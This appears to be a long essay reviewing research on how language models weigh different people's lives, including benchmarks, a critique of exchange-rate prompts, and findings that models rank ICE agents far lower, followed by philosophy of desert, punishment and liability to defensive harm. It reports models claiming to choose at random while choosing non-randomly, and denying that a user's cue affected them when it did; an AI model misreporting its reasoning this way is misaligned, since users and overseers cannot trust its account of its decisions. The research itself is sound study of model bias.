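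People can stereotype veterans without valuing their lives less. Makovska and colleagues cite research in which Americans associated combat veterans with mental illness, substance abuse and violence, yet did not discriminate against them. Some of the benchmark's stereotypes are flattering, such as the expectation that veterans must be unbreakable. A model with that stereotype could save the veteran first, or save him last because he can supposedly cope. Makovska and colleagues also note that an earlier evaluation of language models' decisions explicitly left out veteran status.

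Two larger projects don't cover these roles. One, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, tests more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by having them choose between named people, companies or countries. The questions about people include whom the model cares about more, along with questions about trust and influence. A low score for a particular general might reflect the model's opinion of that person's record, so it would be weak evidence of how the model values soldiers as a group. The dashboard also doesn't vary the number of people, so its scores can't give an exchange rate.

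The second project, White Circle's *KillBench* (2026), tests 15 models on life-and-death choices, with 20 scenarios and over 1.35 million runs. Each scenario presents four people who are identical except for one attribute, such as nationality, religion or body type. The model must pick one to rescue or, in the military scenarios, to target. An unbiased model would pick each person about 25 per cent of the time. All 15 models departed from this rate by more than chance would explain.

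KillBench can't show whether a model prefers one profession to another, because all four people in each test have the same profession. White Circle's *KillBench Collector*, the code behind the benchmark, repeats each test with everyone as engineers, then as doctors, then as teachers. This design could show whether, for example, bias against a nationality shrinks when everyone is a doctor, but White Circle reports no results by profession. The benchmark includes no police officers, soldiers or prisoners.

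Models often wrote that they were choosing at random while picking the same religion or nationality more than 40 per cent of the time over hundreds of runs. Chance is not a plausible explanation. In 300 random choices among four people, each person should be chosen about 75 times, with a standard deviation of 7.5. A count of 120, or 40 per cent, would be six standard deviations too high. Reading a model's explanations is therefore not enough to tell whether it disfavors police officers.

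How often the models refused to choose depended a good deal on the answer format. A test that discards refusals may therefore measure a model's preferences only in the cases where it chose, and those cases will differ between formats.

### Does the model understand the question?

The blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the original exchange-rate experiment and argued that models may misread the prompt. The prompt describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the answer as a choice about whom to save. A model could instead treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, since nothing in the prompt indicates that the people in the other option will die.

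Someone who values every life equally can still welcome news of one person's recovery more than news of another's. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news that a person there has recovered from it is simply good. News that a person in the United States has recovered from malaria also suggests that the disease may be spreading there, so a reader could reasonably welcome it less without caring less about Americans.

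To remove the ambiguity, nostalgebraist rewrote the options so that each one stated what happened to both groups. For example, one option might be that 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims survive and 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, though the ratios did not fall all the way to 1 to 1.

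Mantas Mazeika replied that the researchers had meant to ask about states of the world, but agreed that they should have made it clearer whether the options excluded each other. He thought the malaria example didn't apply, since people everywhere die of terminal illnesses and the experiment never named a disease. He also said that the exchange rates hardly moved when the researchers added that the people would otherwise die. But that addition covers only the people in the option the model picks, and the model may still not take it to mean that the others die. The rewritten version states that the others die, and the ratios shrank with that wording.

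Mazeika and nostalgebraist also disagreed about whether GPT-4o mini prefers receiving $30 to a stranger surviving a terminal illness. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, the model chose the money and defended the choice by pointing out how useful it would be. Mazeika tried the same prompt and got the opposite answer over 95 per cent of the time. When nostalgebraist tried again, the model sometimes chose the money and sometimes the stranger's survival. This exchange is weak evidence for either side. The comparison between the two wordings is better evidence that the size of a ratio depends on the prompt.

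In the same discussion, Mazeika also said that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. He compared the two sets of results to a person's quick and considered judgments. If the same holds for ICE agents, the disparities Arctotherium found may largely disappear when the model reasons first. That would be reassuring about a hospital system that reasons through each case, but less so about one that its operators have set to answer instantly to save time or money.

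Nobody seems to have published the immigration results with the rewritten options, or with reasoning switched on and off. nostalgebraist found that preferences about religion and nationality shrank, but a preference about ICE agents could shrink less or more.

### What happens when a model can decline to prefer anyone

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was producing the preferences. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the 11 countries in the original exchange-rate experiment, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale without it. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on the five-point scale, but again ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale.

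GPT-4o may value everyone equally and break ties consistently when it must, but that can't fully explain a ratio of ten to one. A model that only broke ties would save the larger group whenever the sizes differed, and its exchange rate would be close to 1. The explanation works better if the model's choices also depend little on how many people are in each group, because then a slight tendency to favor one country can produce a large ratio, as in the example with the teachers. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment can't confirm this.

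A less charitable interpretation is that the neutral option lets the model give the socially acceptable answer. Developers train models to say that all lives matter equally, and a prejudiced person might also tick "No preference". The five-point result is probably the better guide for an adviser that can always decline to rank people. A dispatch system with one ambulance has no neutral option, so the four-point result is more relevant there.

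### The setting and the user's own words

Mazeika defended the exchange rates partly by arguing that they were stable. They changed little when the researchers rephrased the question or put it in the middle of long records of software work, but those records had nothing to do with the choice. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* varied the task the model was doing when it chose, presenting each pair of outcomes as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven world regions.

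The overall ranking was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. A high correlation is expected because the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to receiving one dollar, and almost any sensible ranking would put those far apart. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two most dissimilar settings averaged 0.71. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest overall and 3.68 times the smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it was asked a bare question.

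The factor of 2.47 doesn't carry over directly to ICE agents, because the researchers divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Arctotherium's rates compare numbers of people. The researchers' ratio can also change sharply when the denominator is close to zero, which may partly explain why one pair in ten shifted by a factor of about 22 or more. If a typical change of setting did shrink GPT-5's rate of 33 to 1 by a factor of 2.47, the rate would still be about 13 to 1, so the preference would be much weaker but would remain.

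A single sentence in the prompt can also change a model's choice. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* tested five models by asking them to save one of two groups, each with one to ten people. It then added a short cue favoring one group, such as the user's own preference, and separately tried the same cue favoring the other. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness, but again not occupation. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when the questions were repeated without a cue.

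Comparing the two directions revealed preferences that the plain question had missed. A model isn't really neutral if it saves police officers half the time when nobody expresses a view, but 55 per cent of the time when the user likes the police and 20 per cent when the user dislikes them. In the audit, 44 per cent of the cases that looked neutral at first were lopsided in this way. An exchange rate of 1 to 1 for police officers therefore doesn't rule out unequal treatment when users express their own opinions, as people who ask a chatbot about ICE often will.

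In about 18 per cent of the cases where a cue made a significant difference, it had the opposite effect to the one intended. When researchers asked the models about a sample of these choices, from this task and a second test of social bias, the models usually identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected them. Reasoning made the models less responsive to a user's wishes or feelings, but considerably more responsive to examples in which someone had already chosen one group over the other.

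### Would a model act on these preferences?

The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would act on its rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person, for example by recommending a military plan that would sacrifice nine Americans to save one Japanese person, or by multiplying the benefits of a Japanese charity by ten. Mazeika argues that preferences about hypothetical cases are worth knowing about anyway. If a person said they hated people from some country, most of us would worry before they had harmed anyone.

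In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect how hard a model works. They first fitted utilities for seven newer models, covering religions, nationalities, animal species and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked highly, such as saving people of a favored nationality, and sometimes one it had ranked low.

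The prize made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. Judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the one written for the highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time. Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 77 per cent of the time, so they were capable of better work. They also did somewhat worse work when winning would fund a plainly harmful cause.

This is good evidence that a model with a low exchange rate for ICE agents won't quietly work less hard on their behalf. It's weaker evidence about how a model would allocate help, such as an ambulance, because that is a choice between people and resembles the original test more than writing an essay does. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations followed the models' measured preferences. Donation advice is closer to the cases at issue here, and a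 test where a user asks how to divide a fund between injured officers and injured bystanders would be closer still.

### Role, politics or the tone of a label

The finding that models rank ICE agents low is more credible than any particular ratio. It held for models from several companies in two countries, while the ratios ranged from 33:1 to 7,000:1 for nearly the same comparison. It is less clear why the models rank them low.

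The models might be responding to the role. ICE agents arrest and detain people, and a model could disfavor anyone whose job involves using force. The remark about other law enforcers gives this some support, but it comes without figures. The role could also matter because of expected consequences. If a model predicts that an agent who recovers will carry out more deportations, and that these will cause suffering, it could choose against the agent while giving everyone's welfare equal weight.

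Politics may also help explain why models value ICE agents so little. ICE is among the most contested agencies in the United States, and a model may treat working for it as a political affiliation. Arctotherium later reported that models discriminate consistently by political affiliation, which makes this plausible. But general sympathy for immigrants can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans more than four times as much as skilled immigrants and still valued ICE agents far less than either group.

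Or the models might be responding to the tone of the words "ICE agent", which appear in a lot of angry writing. The gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" is strong evidence that tone matters. Tone may explain most of the result, though ICE agents scored below "illegal aliens", which is also a hostile phrase.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. It would describe people in four ways and measure each group's exchange rate against an ordinary postal worker. The explanations predict different patterns:

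| Description | If the role matters | If the affiliation matters | If the tone matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE agent | low | low | low |
| Officer of the federal immigration service | low | low | normal |
| Payroll clerk at the federal immigration service | normal | low | normal |
| Norwegian border guard | low | normal | normal |

More than one explanation could be true. The scores would then fall in between, and the fitted curves would give the size of each effect. Replacing the immigration officers with soldiers, police officers or prison guards would extend the test to roles that nobody has measured.

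Each option should state what happens to both groups, to avoid the problem nostalgebraist raised. The groups should range from one person to a hundred, and the researchers should publish the slopes as well as the ratios, so that readers can tell whether a model values a group less or just responds little to numbers. With five group sizes, both orders and ten repetitions, comparing the four descriptions and the postal worker would take 5,000 answers from each model, or 10,000 with reasoning both on and off. That is less than 1 per cent of the runs in KillBench.

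A fifth description, a retired ICE agent, would help test whether models value agents less because of the deportations they might carry out. A retired agent will not deport anyone, so if future deportations were the only reason for the low score, he should score about the same as the postal worker. If his score stayed low, the reason would be his past work or his former employer. Adding a retired payroll clerk from the same agency would help show which.

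## Should a wrongdoer's welfare count for less?

Other things being equal, a model is wrong to save a bystander before a convicted murderer only if the murderer's welfare should count as much as the bystander's. Philosophers disagree about whether it should. Those who would count it for less disagree about how much less, and for how long after the crime.

### Equal weight

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, explicitly counted criminals' interests equally with everyone else's. In *The Rationale of Punishment* he wrote that an offender belongs to the community as much as the person he injured does, and that there is just as much reason to consider his interests. Bentham accepted prisons because he thought society could sacrifice part of an offender's interest to protect everyone else. But he counted the pain of punishment as an evil that some benefit had to outweigh.

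Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He said he felt a strong moral aversion to making wrongdoers suffer when nobody benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his suggestion that a utilitarian could take "he deserves a reward" to mean that rewarding him will encourage similar services. Extended to punishment, this definition has the awkward implication that an innocent man would deserve to hang if hanging him would deter a wave of cruel crimes. A utilitarian probably does better to say that desert has no weight of its own than to redefine it as expedience.

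Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion by thinking about free will. He wrote in *On What Matters* that we can deserve gratitude, praise and moral criticism, but that "no one could ever deserve to suffer". In the same passage, reproduced in the blog tribute *In Memoriam*, he added that no one could deserve to be less happy either. This seems to rule out milder penalties as well as pain. He reasoned that to deserve suffering, we would have to be responsible for our own characters in a way that nobody can be.

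Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) defends a related view with four cases in which a man called Plum commits the same selfish murder. In the first, neuroscientists directly control his reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at birth to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to reason that way, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Most people think Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth either. Defenders of desert either look for a difference, such as the fact that nobody manipulates the ordinary Plum, or accept that even the manipulated Plum could be blameworthy if he understood and endorsed what he was doing.

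Gregg Caruso, who shares Pereboom's scepticism, argues in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021) that a state may detain dangerous offenders for the same reason it may quarantine people who carry a disease. A person in quarantine has done nothing to make his pain matter less, so on this view a paramedic should treat the murderer's pain like anyone else's.

Saul Smilansky argues that even if nobody deserves anything, a rescuer can't rank people however she likes. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the philosopher Shelly Kagan's 2012 book *The Geometry of Desert*, he thinks people start from a moral baseline, such as the presumption of innocence, and that we need desert to justify treating anyone worse than that, so without desert everyone stays at the baseline.

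### Desert as merit and desert as fit

W. D. Ross gave the best-known argument for counting a wrongdoer's welfare for less in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two worlds with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the second, the reverse is true. Ross expected almost everyone to judge the first world much better, and concluded that happiness in proportion to virtue is good in itself.

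Utilitarians can take desert into account when they add up welfare. Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, describes a society of Haves, who are cruel and live on stolen goods, and Have Nots, who are kind and have suffered all their lives. Extra goods would bring the same pleasure to either group, but giving them to the Haves seems plainly unjust. Feldman proposes that the value of a pleasure or pain should depend on how much of it the person deserves as well as how much they get.

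In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius sets out Feldman's principles that pain is worse than usual when it happens to someone who deserves pleasure, and less bad than usual when it happens to someone who deserves pain. If a person deserves neither, it is exactly as bad as it feels. What a person deserves depends partly on moral worth, but also on past efforts, legitimate claims, and whether they have had more or less than their share of pleasure.

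Persson (1997) pointed out in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* that Feldman's theory can be read in two main ways. On the merit reading, each unit of welfare is worth more when it goes to someone more deserving. On the fit reading, value depends on how close people come to getting what they deserve. The two readings can conflict. Feldman assigns a value of −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure but gets only one. That makes sense as a penalty for poor fit, but on the merit reading that single unit should be especially valuable.

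The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple formula for fit, in which w is the welfare a person gets and d is the welfare they deserve:

Value = w − |w − d|

A person's contribution is their welfare minus the gap between that welfare and what they deserve. Someone who deserves 20 and gets 10 contributes 10 − 10 = 0. Raising them to 20 brings their contribution to 20, so those ten units count double. Raising them to 30 leaves it at 30 − 10 = 20, so the next ten units count for nothing. Welfare therefore has a weight of 2 up to the deserved level and 0 above it, whoever the person is.

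### Kagan's mountains

*The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005), a lecture that preceded the book, starts with an explosion in a factory. Two workers, Amos and Boris, are in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither was at fault, we should flip a coin. If Boris caused the explosion through carelessness, Kagan says, most of us would give the dose to Amos. He calls this principle "fault forfeits first".

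The simplest way to apply the principle is with a multiplier, which is a welfare weight below 1. As with the drunk driver, someone with a lower weight can still come first if he stands to gain enough more. Kagan uses multipliers to distinguish moderates from retributivists. Moderates think nobody deserves to suffer, so they keep every multiplier at zero or above. Retributivists allow negative multipliers, so they think relieving a sufficiently vicious person's pain makes things worse.

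Kagan then rejects multipliers as too crude. With a negative multiplier, the more a vicious person suffers the better, without limit, but even retributivists think punishment can be excessive. He replaces the multiplier with a mountain-shaped graph. The horizontal axis shows how well a person's life goes, and the vertical axis shows how good that is from the standpoint of desert. The peak is the level the person deserves, and value falls on both sides because it is bad to get either less or more than you deserve.

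The slopes differ between people. If a saint and a sinner are each about to end up 10 units short of what they deserve, and we can help only one, Kagan thinks we should help the saint. The saint's mountain must therefore be steeper on the side where she has too little. If one of them has to get 10 units too many, Kagan would also prefer it to be the saint, so the sinner's mountain must be steeper on the side where he has too much.

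### One painkiller, two patients

Suppose a tree falls on a bus shelter and injures two strangers, a woman who has led a decent life and a man who murdered his business partner many years ago. They are in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller, which would make either person's life 10 units better. Suppose she deserves a life worth 60 units and he deserves one worth −20. Without the drug, her life will be worth 40. His will be worth 30 if he was never caught and prospered, or −40 if he spent decades in a brutal prison.

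The table gives the value of sparing each of them the pain.

| Account | Sparing the woman | Sparing the man, if he prospered | Sparing the man, after the brutal prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain utilitarianism | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Feldman, merit reading | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Feldman, fit reading | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Kagan | 10 | −12 | 4 |

Plain utilitarians would flip a coin to decide who gets the dose. In the merit row, the woman's desert is assumed to make her pain 1.5 times as bad, and the man's to make his only 40 per cent as bad. On these figures she should get the dose, but a second dose should go to him. According to Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, Feldman doesn't fix such rates and calls his own numbers "somewhat arbitrary". Feldman also considers letting deserved pain count as good, which would turn the man's 4 into a negative number.

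On the fit reading, sparing the man is worth nothing if he prospered, because he already has more than he deserves. If he went to the brutal prison, he has less than he deserves, and sparing him is worth as much as sparing the other patient.

Kagan gives no values for the slopes in his account, so I have to supply them. The woman's slope is 1 and the man's is 0.4 when they have less than they deserve, and the man's is 1.2 when he has more than he deserves.

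The woman comes first whichever life the man has led. If there is a second dose, using it to relieve his pain brings him closer to what he deserves if he endured the brutal prison, but further from it if he prospered.

This last result holds even if the murderer doesn't deserve to suffer. If a moderate moved the murderer's peak from −20 to 20, a murderer whose life is worth 30 would still have more than he deserves. But Kagan's graph measures only value from the standpoint of desert, and he accepts that other values can outweigh it. Relieving pain is probably one of them.

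Kagan's account can also give priority to sparing the murderer, so it doesn't imply a rule of always saving the innocent person first. If the woman's life were already worth 80, she would have more than she deserves, and sparing her would be slightly bad from the standpoint of desert (−5, with a slope of 0.5 on that side). Sparing the man after the brutal prison would still be worth 4.

Kagan adds a comparative principle, on which people should fall short of their peaks by the same vertical distance. The woman is 20 units of welfare short, which is a drop of 20 on her steep slope. The man's slope is gentler, so he would have to be 50 units short to match her. This principle alone therefore has the harsh consequence that a man who has already suffered 20 units too much has not yet suffered enough. Kagan's non-comparative principle counts against making him suffer more, and Kagan leaves open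 how to weigh the two.

### Good, less bad or only a tie-breaker

Someone who gives the woman the only dose might believe that the man's suffering is good, that it is bad but less bad than hers, or that it is equally bad and his guilt breaks the tie. Two changes to the case would distinguish these beliefs.

| Belief about the man's suffering | One dose, equal pain | A second dose is available | One dose, which would spare him 12 units and her 10 |
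|---|---|---|---|
| It is good | Woman | Withhold it from him | Woman |
| It is less bad (a weight of 0.4) | Woman | Give it to him | Woman |
| It is equally bad, and guilt breaks ties | Woman | Give it to him | Man |

The Moral Machine comparisons between a lone criminal and a lone adult resemble the first of these columns, so they can't show which belief people hold or which one a model has learned from people.

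Some arguments for desert support weaker conclusions than others. Ross's two worlds contain the same total welfare, so using desert only as a tie-breaker would be enough to rank the first above the second, although it wouldn't explain why the first is *much* better. A reader could also object to the saints' misery in the second world without thinking that the sinners' misery in the first does any good.

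Kagan's factory case begins with equal pain, so it too supports only a tie-breaker. To get a discount, he adds the judgment that guilt and need trade off, so that the guiltier someone is, the more his need must exceed the other person's before he is helped first. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle the size of the discount. The case is also doubtful evidence about desert, because Boris caused the explosion that hurt Amos, and this may give Amos a special claim against him based on liability. If Boris had instead been careless in another factory ten years earlier, fewer people would probably say he should be helped last.

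Withholding the second dose from the murderer takes a stronger judgment than that his pain is less bad. A retributivist could hold that he deserves to suffer, and a moderate could hold that his life is already going better than he deserves. But even those who think that some people deserve to suffer need not think that deserved suffering is good overall. Thomas Hurka, whom Arrhenius quotes, thinks we should respond to just punishment with both satisfaction that justice is being done and pain at the suffering. For example, the murderer's pain might have a value of −10 as pain and +6 as something deserved, for a total of −4. Someone who holds this view would still give him the second dose.

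Free-will sceptics reject all three beliefs insofar as they rest on desert. A follower of Bentham could accept the tie-breaker, since it doesn't reduce total welfare, but would have no particular reason to prefer it to tossing a coin. The case for a tie-breaker or a small discount therefore seems considerably stronger than the case for thinking a wrongdoer's pain is good. Uncertainty about free will shrinks the discount further. If someone thinks the murderer's weight is equally likely to be 1, as the sceptics hold, or 0.4, they would give him an average weight of 0.7.

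### Luck egalitarianism and the abandoned driver

Some egalitarians let conduct affect people's claims without judging their virtue. They hold that inequality is unfair when it comes from bad luck, such as being born with a disability, and fair when it comes from a person's own choices. On this view, someone who loses their savings in an earthquake has a claim on others, but someone who gambles them away does not.

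Elizabeth Anderson named this view luck egalitarianism in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) and argued that it was far too harsh. In her main example, which is close to the ambulance case, a driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The paramedics learn that he was at fault and has no insurance, and leave him to die at the roadside. She argued that he would have no grounds for complaint under a strict version of luck egalitarianism. The same principle, she argued, would deny publicly funded care to police officers, firefighters, soldiers and miners who are hurt at work, because they chose dangerous jobs.

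Luck egalitarians have several replies. Shlomi Segall, in *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010), argues that equality is only one value among several, and that a separate duty to meet basic needs requires us to treat the driver. A critic can answer that a theory of justice shouldn't need a second principle to reach that result. Others separate responsibility for taking a risk from responsibility for how it turns out. Thousands of drivers make illegal turns and get home safely, so it seems unfair for one of them to die for doing the same thing. They could all pay for the risk in advance, through fines or compulsory insurance, and all get treatment if they are hurt. Anderson suspects that such schemes are paternalistic when they force people to insure for their own good. Richard Arneson would give imprudent people lower priority without abandoning them, which amounts to a welfare weight between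 0 and 1.

The harshness objection is strongest when help is available and someone withholds it. It has much less force against a tie-breaker, since someone has to go without either way. Anderson accepts that a crime can justify taking away some of a person's liberties, but insists that even convicts keep their claim to basic goods such as food, shelter and medical care.

### A crime committed long ago

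Most of us think a murderer deserves a prison sentence, but that doesn't mean he deserves to lie in pain under a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a desert claim often includes a distributor, the person or institution from whom someone deserves something, and a time at which they should get it. A murderer deserves punishment from a court, for a fixed term. If, twenty years later, a paramedic makes him wait for treatment, the punishment comes from the wrong person and at the wrong time.

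This reply works less well against Ross, Feldman and Kagan, who ask how good or bad it is that people fare as they do, regardless of who or what caused it. For them, an old crime can still matter, but the accounts differ on whether punishment can cancel its effect. Under a fixed multiplier, the murderer's welfare counts at 40 per cent for the rest of his life, even after he has served his sentence. On the fit reading, once punishment has brought him down to what he deserves, any further suffering is undeserved, and sparing him counts as much as sparing the woman. Kagan's account lies in between. Punishment raises the value of sparing the man from −12 to 4, but because his slope is gentler, sparing him still counts for less than sparing her.

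Desert is also hard to judge because people change. *Against Desert Part 3*, a blog post, points out that a reformed serial killer seems to deserve better than an active one, so past acts can't be all that matters. Present character can't be all that matters either, because a person who took a pill that made them evil for a day would then deserve as much suffering that day as someone who had been evil all their life. Averaging character over a lifetime also fails, because someone who was evil for 100 million years and has been good for the last thousand would still deserve to suffer. A paramedic faces this difficulty in practice when they know about one conviction from 1996 and nothing about the years since.

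A rescuer who counted old crimes would also have to count the bystander's unrecorded faults and the murderer's years of caring for a sick parent. Smilansky doubts that virtue and vice can be added up, since being generous to one person may never make up for having been cruel to another. Criminal records list only crimes, and only those of people who were caught. If an old, unrelated crime has already been punished, the case for treating it as more than a tie-breaker is weak, and there is a good case for ignoring it altogether.

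### Police officers, guards and guilt by affiliation

Being a prison guard passes some of the usual tests for a basis of desert. It is a fact about the person, and most guards are responsible for having taken the job. But guards behave very differently. One talks a prisoner out of suicide, another beats prisoners for fun, and a third does neither in thirty years. If desert depends on virtue and vice, these guards deserve different things, so we can't judge what the person lying under the tree deserves just from knowing that they are a prison guard.

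A person's particular acts can establish culpability or desert that their role alone does not. A guard who beats prisoners is culpable for the beatings, and probably more so because the prisoners depended on him. A guard who falsifies the report to protect a colleague is also culpable, though less so. An officer who runs into a burning house may deserve gratitude for that act, as may a plumber who does the same.

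Joining or staying in an organisation can itself be wrong. When the Nuremberg tribunal declared the SS a criminal organisation in 1946, it held that criminal guilt is personal and warned against mass punishment. It therefore excluded members whom the state had drafted without a choice and members who didn't know of the organisation's criminal purposes, unless they had taken part in the crimes themselves. Similar conditions are a sensible guide outside the courtroom. Blame for what a group does can pass to a member who knew about the wrong, had a real chance to refuse or leave, and either helped it along or chose to belong to a group that existed to commit it. These conditions usually exclude a payroll clerk at an agency with a few brutal officers, but they include a clerk who knowingly and willingly arranges transport for a massacre, even if that clerk never uses violence.

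Hannah Arendt distinguished guilt, which is always individual, from political responsibility, which people can share simply by belonging to a community. Citizens may have to pay reparations for a war they opposed. Their shared responsibility is a reason to tax them, but it doesn't make their pain less important.

Someone might reply that a role is at least evidence of conduct. Suppose one guard in ten has beaten prisoners, and that a guard who has done so should have a weight of 0.4. The average weight for a guard whose record we don't know is then:

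0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

This discount could do little more than break a tie, and it would penalise nine innocent guards for what the tenth did. Even if every guard were as guilty as the tenth, one other person would be worth only two and a half guards. Arctotherium found that Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one native-born American as much as 100 or more ICE agents. To justify that ratio by desert, one would have to give an agent's welfare a weight of 0.01 or less because of a job title alone.

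## When should the person who caused a danger bear the harm?

In Kagan's factory case, any claim Amos may have against Boris, the careless worker, depends on the link between Boris's act and Amos's injury, not on Boris's moral character. Philosophers who write about self-defence have studied such links closely.

If a man attacks a woman with a knife and she can survive only by killing him, almost everyone thinks she may. The usual explanation is that he is liable to harm, so he has no right against this particular act of defence. The greater good can't explain it, since one person dies either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such an attacker with a workman killed by a runaway trolley that someone diverted to save five other people. The workman keeps his right to life, and many people think he is due compensation, whereas the attacker is due none and may not fight back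 when the woman defends herself.

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) also distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody has to die, but there is no such reason if he is merely liable. If the attacker's knife breaks and he gives up, a retributivist might still want him to suffer, but liability no longer gives anyone a reason to hurt him, because hurting him would protect nobody. Even during the attack, he was liable only to harm that would help stop it, and his liability didn't imply that his pain was good.

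### Why liability is not a lower welfare weight

McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, argues that liability can't be treated as a discount on the attacker's welfare. Suppose each attacker has a weight of 0.1 and the victim has a weight of 1. She could kill nine attackers to save herself (0.9 against 1), but she would have to let eleven of them kill her (1.1 against 1). Most people think she may defend herself against any number of murderers. A weight of zero would remove the limit, but it would also imply that she has no reason to stun the attackers instead of killing them, and she clearly does.

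McMahan leaves the attackers' weights at 1 and treats justice as a separate reason for protecting the victim. Once she is safe, further harm to them is as objectionable as harm to anyone else. A language model that reasoned this way would not use a fixed ratio to weigh harm to attackers against harm to victims. It would favour the victim during the attack and treat everyone equally in the next emergency.

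### The attacker, the careful driver and the falling man

Theorists agree that a culpable attacker is liable, but disagree about people who endanger others through little or no fault of their own. One example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car has a brake failure as she approaches a pedestrian. Another is a man who will crush a sunbather because someone pushed him off a cliff.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gives the most permissive account in *Self-Defense* (1991). She starts with a man who drives a truck at you out of hatred, when you can stop him only by blowing up the truck. She then supposes that the driver is blameless, because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In her third case, a heavy man falls towards you, and you can save yourself only by moving an awning so that he lands on the road instead. She thinks you may save yourself in all three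 cases, for the same reason:

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. He will violate that right unless you kill him.
3. He therefore has no right that you not kill him.

Thomson thinks that when your life is at stake, it makes no difference whether the person endangering you is at fault. She leaves open whether fault matters for lesser harms, such as the loss of a foot. She also thinks that a passer-by may help you and that the person endangering you is not permitted to fight back.

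Critics reply that a falling man can no more violate a right than a falling stone can. Thomson's defenders can answer that people, unlike stones, have duties, and that someone can fail in a duty without doing anything, as when he forgets a lunch he promised to attend. A harder case is a person who innocently blocks your escape from a fire. Thomson says you may not kill him. But if he were blocking you maliciously, he would seem to be liable, even though his causal role would be exactly the same.

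McMahan holds that liability requires moral responsibility for an unjust threat, though not blame. The falling man isn't liable because he isn't responsible for the threat he poses. The careful driver is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that cars sometimes go out of control. McMahan contrasts her with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. Pressing "send" would kill someone, but the man couldn't have foreseen that, so he isn't liable.

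A tiny foreseeable risk is a weak basis for deciding who dies. Seth Lazar objects that the pedestrian could also have foreseen that a car might go out of control near her, so perhaps the two should toss a coin. McMahan answers that the driver put the pedestrian in danger, while the pedestrian did nothing comparable to the driver. He admits that this difference is slight and uses it to decide who dies only because the two can't share the harm. He also considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control on the way to an accident. He can find no principled line between this driver, a parent taking a child to the doctor and someone taking a dog to the vet, so he concludes that the ambulance driver seems to be liable too.

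On Jonathan Quong's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person's liability depends on what her evidence permitted her to do and whether that permission rested on a mistake about someone else's rights. Careful driving benefits everyone enough to justify its risks, so pedestrians have no right against it. A careful driver who endangers a pedestrian therefore denies nobody a right and isn't liable. A homeowner is liable if she shoots at a harmless visitor because she reasonably mistakes him for his murderous twin. Her evidence permits her to shoot only because it suggests that he has lost his right not to be shot, which he still has.

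David Clark thinks this account is too narrow, because a mistake about whether anyone is in danger can also make a person liable. An example might be an engineer who blows up a building she wrongly believes is empty. Her mistake is about who is inside, not about anyone's rights.

Quong doesn't think the falling man is liable either, but he still thinks the person below may defend herself. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, he called such cases tragic because neither party has done anything wrong, and said that the person below has a permission of her own to infringe the falling man's rights. He added that this permission needs limits, or it would let her grab a bystander as a shield.

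The table adds a stricter view, which Kimberly Ferzan defends, on which only blameworthy people are liable.

| Account | Culpable attacker | Careful driver | Falling man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferzan | liable | not liable | not liable |
| Thomson | liable | liable | liable |
| McMahan | liable | liable | not liable |
| Quong | liable | not liable | not liable, but the person below may defend herself |

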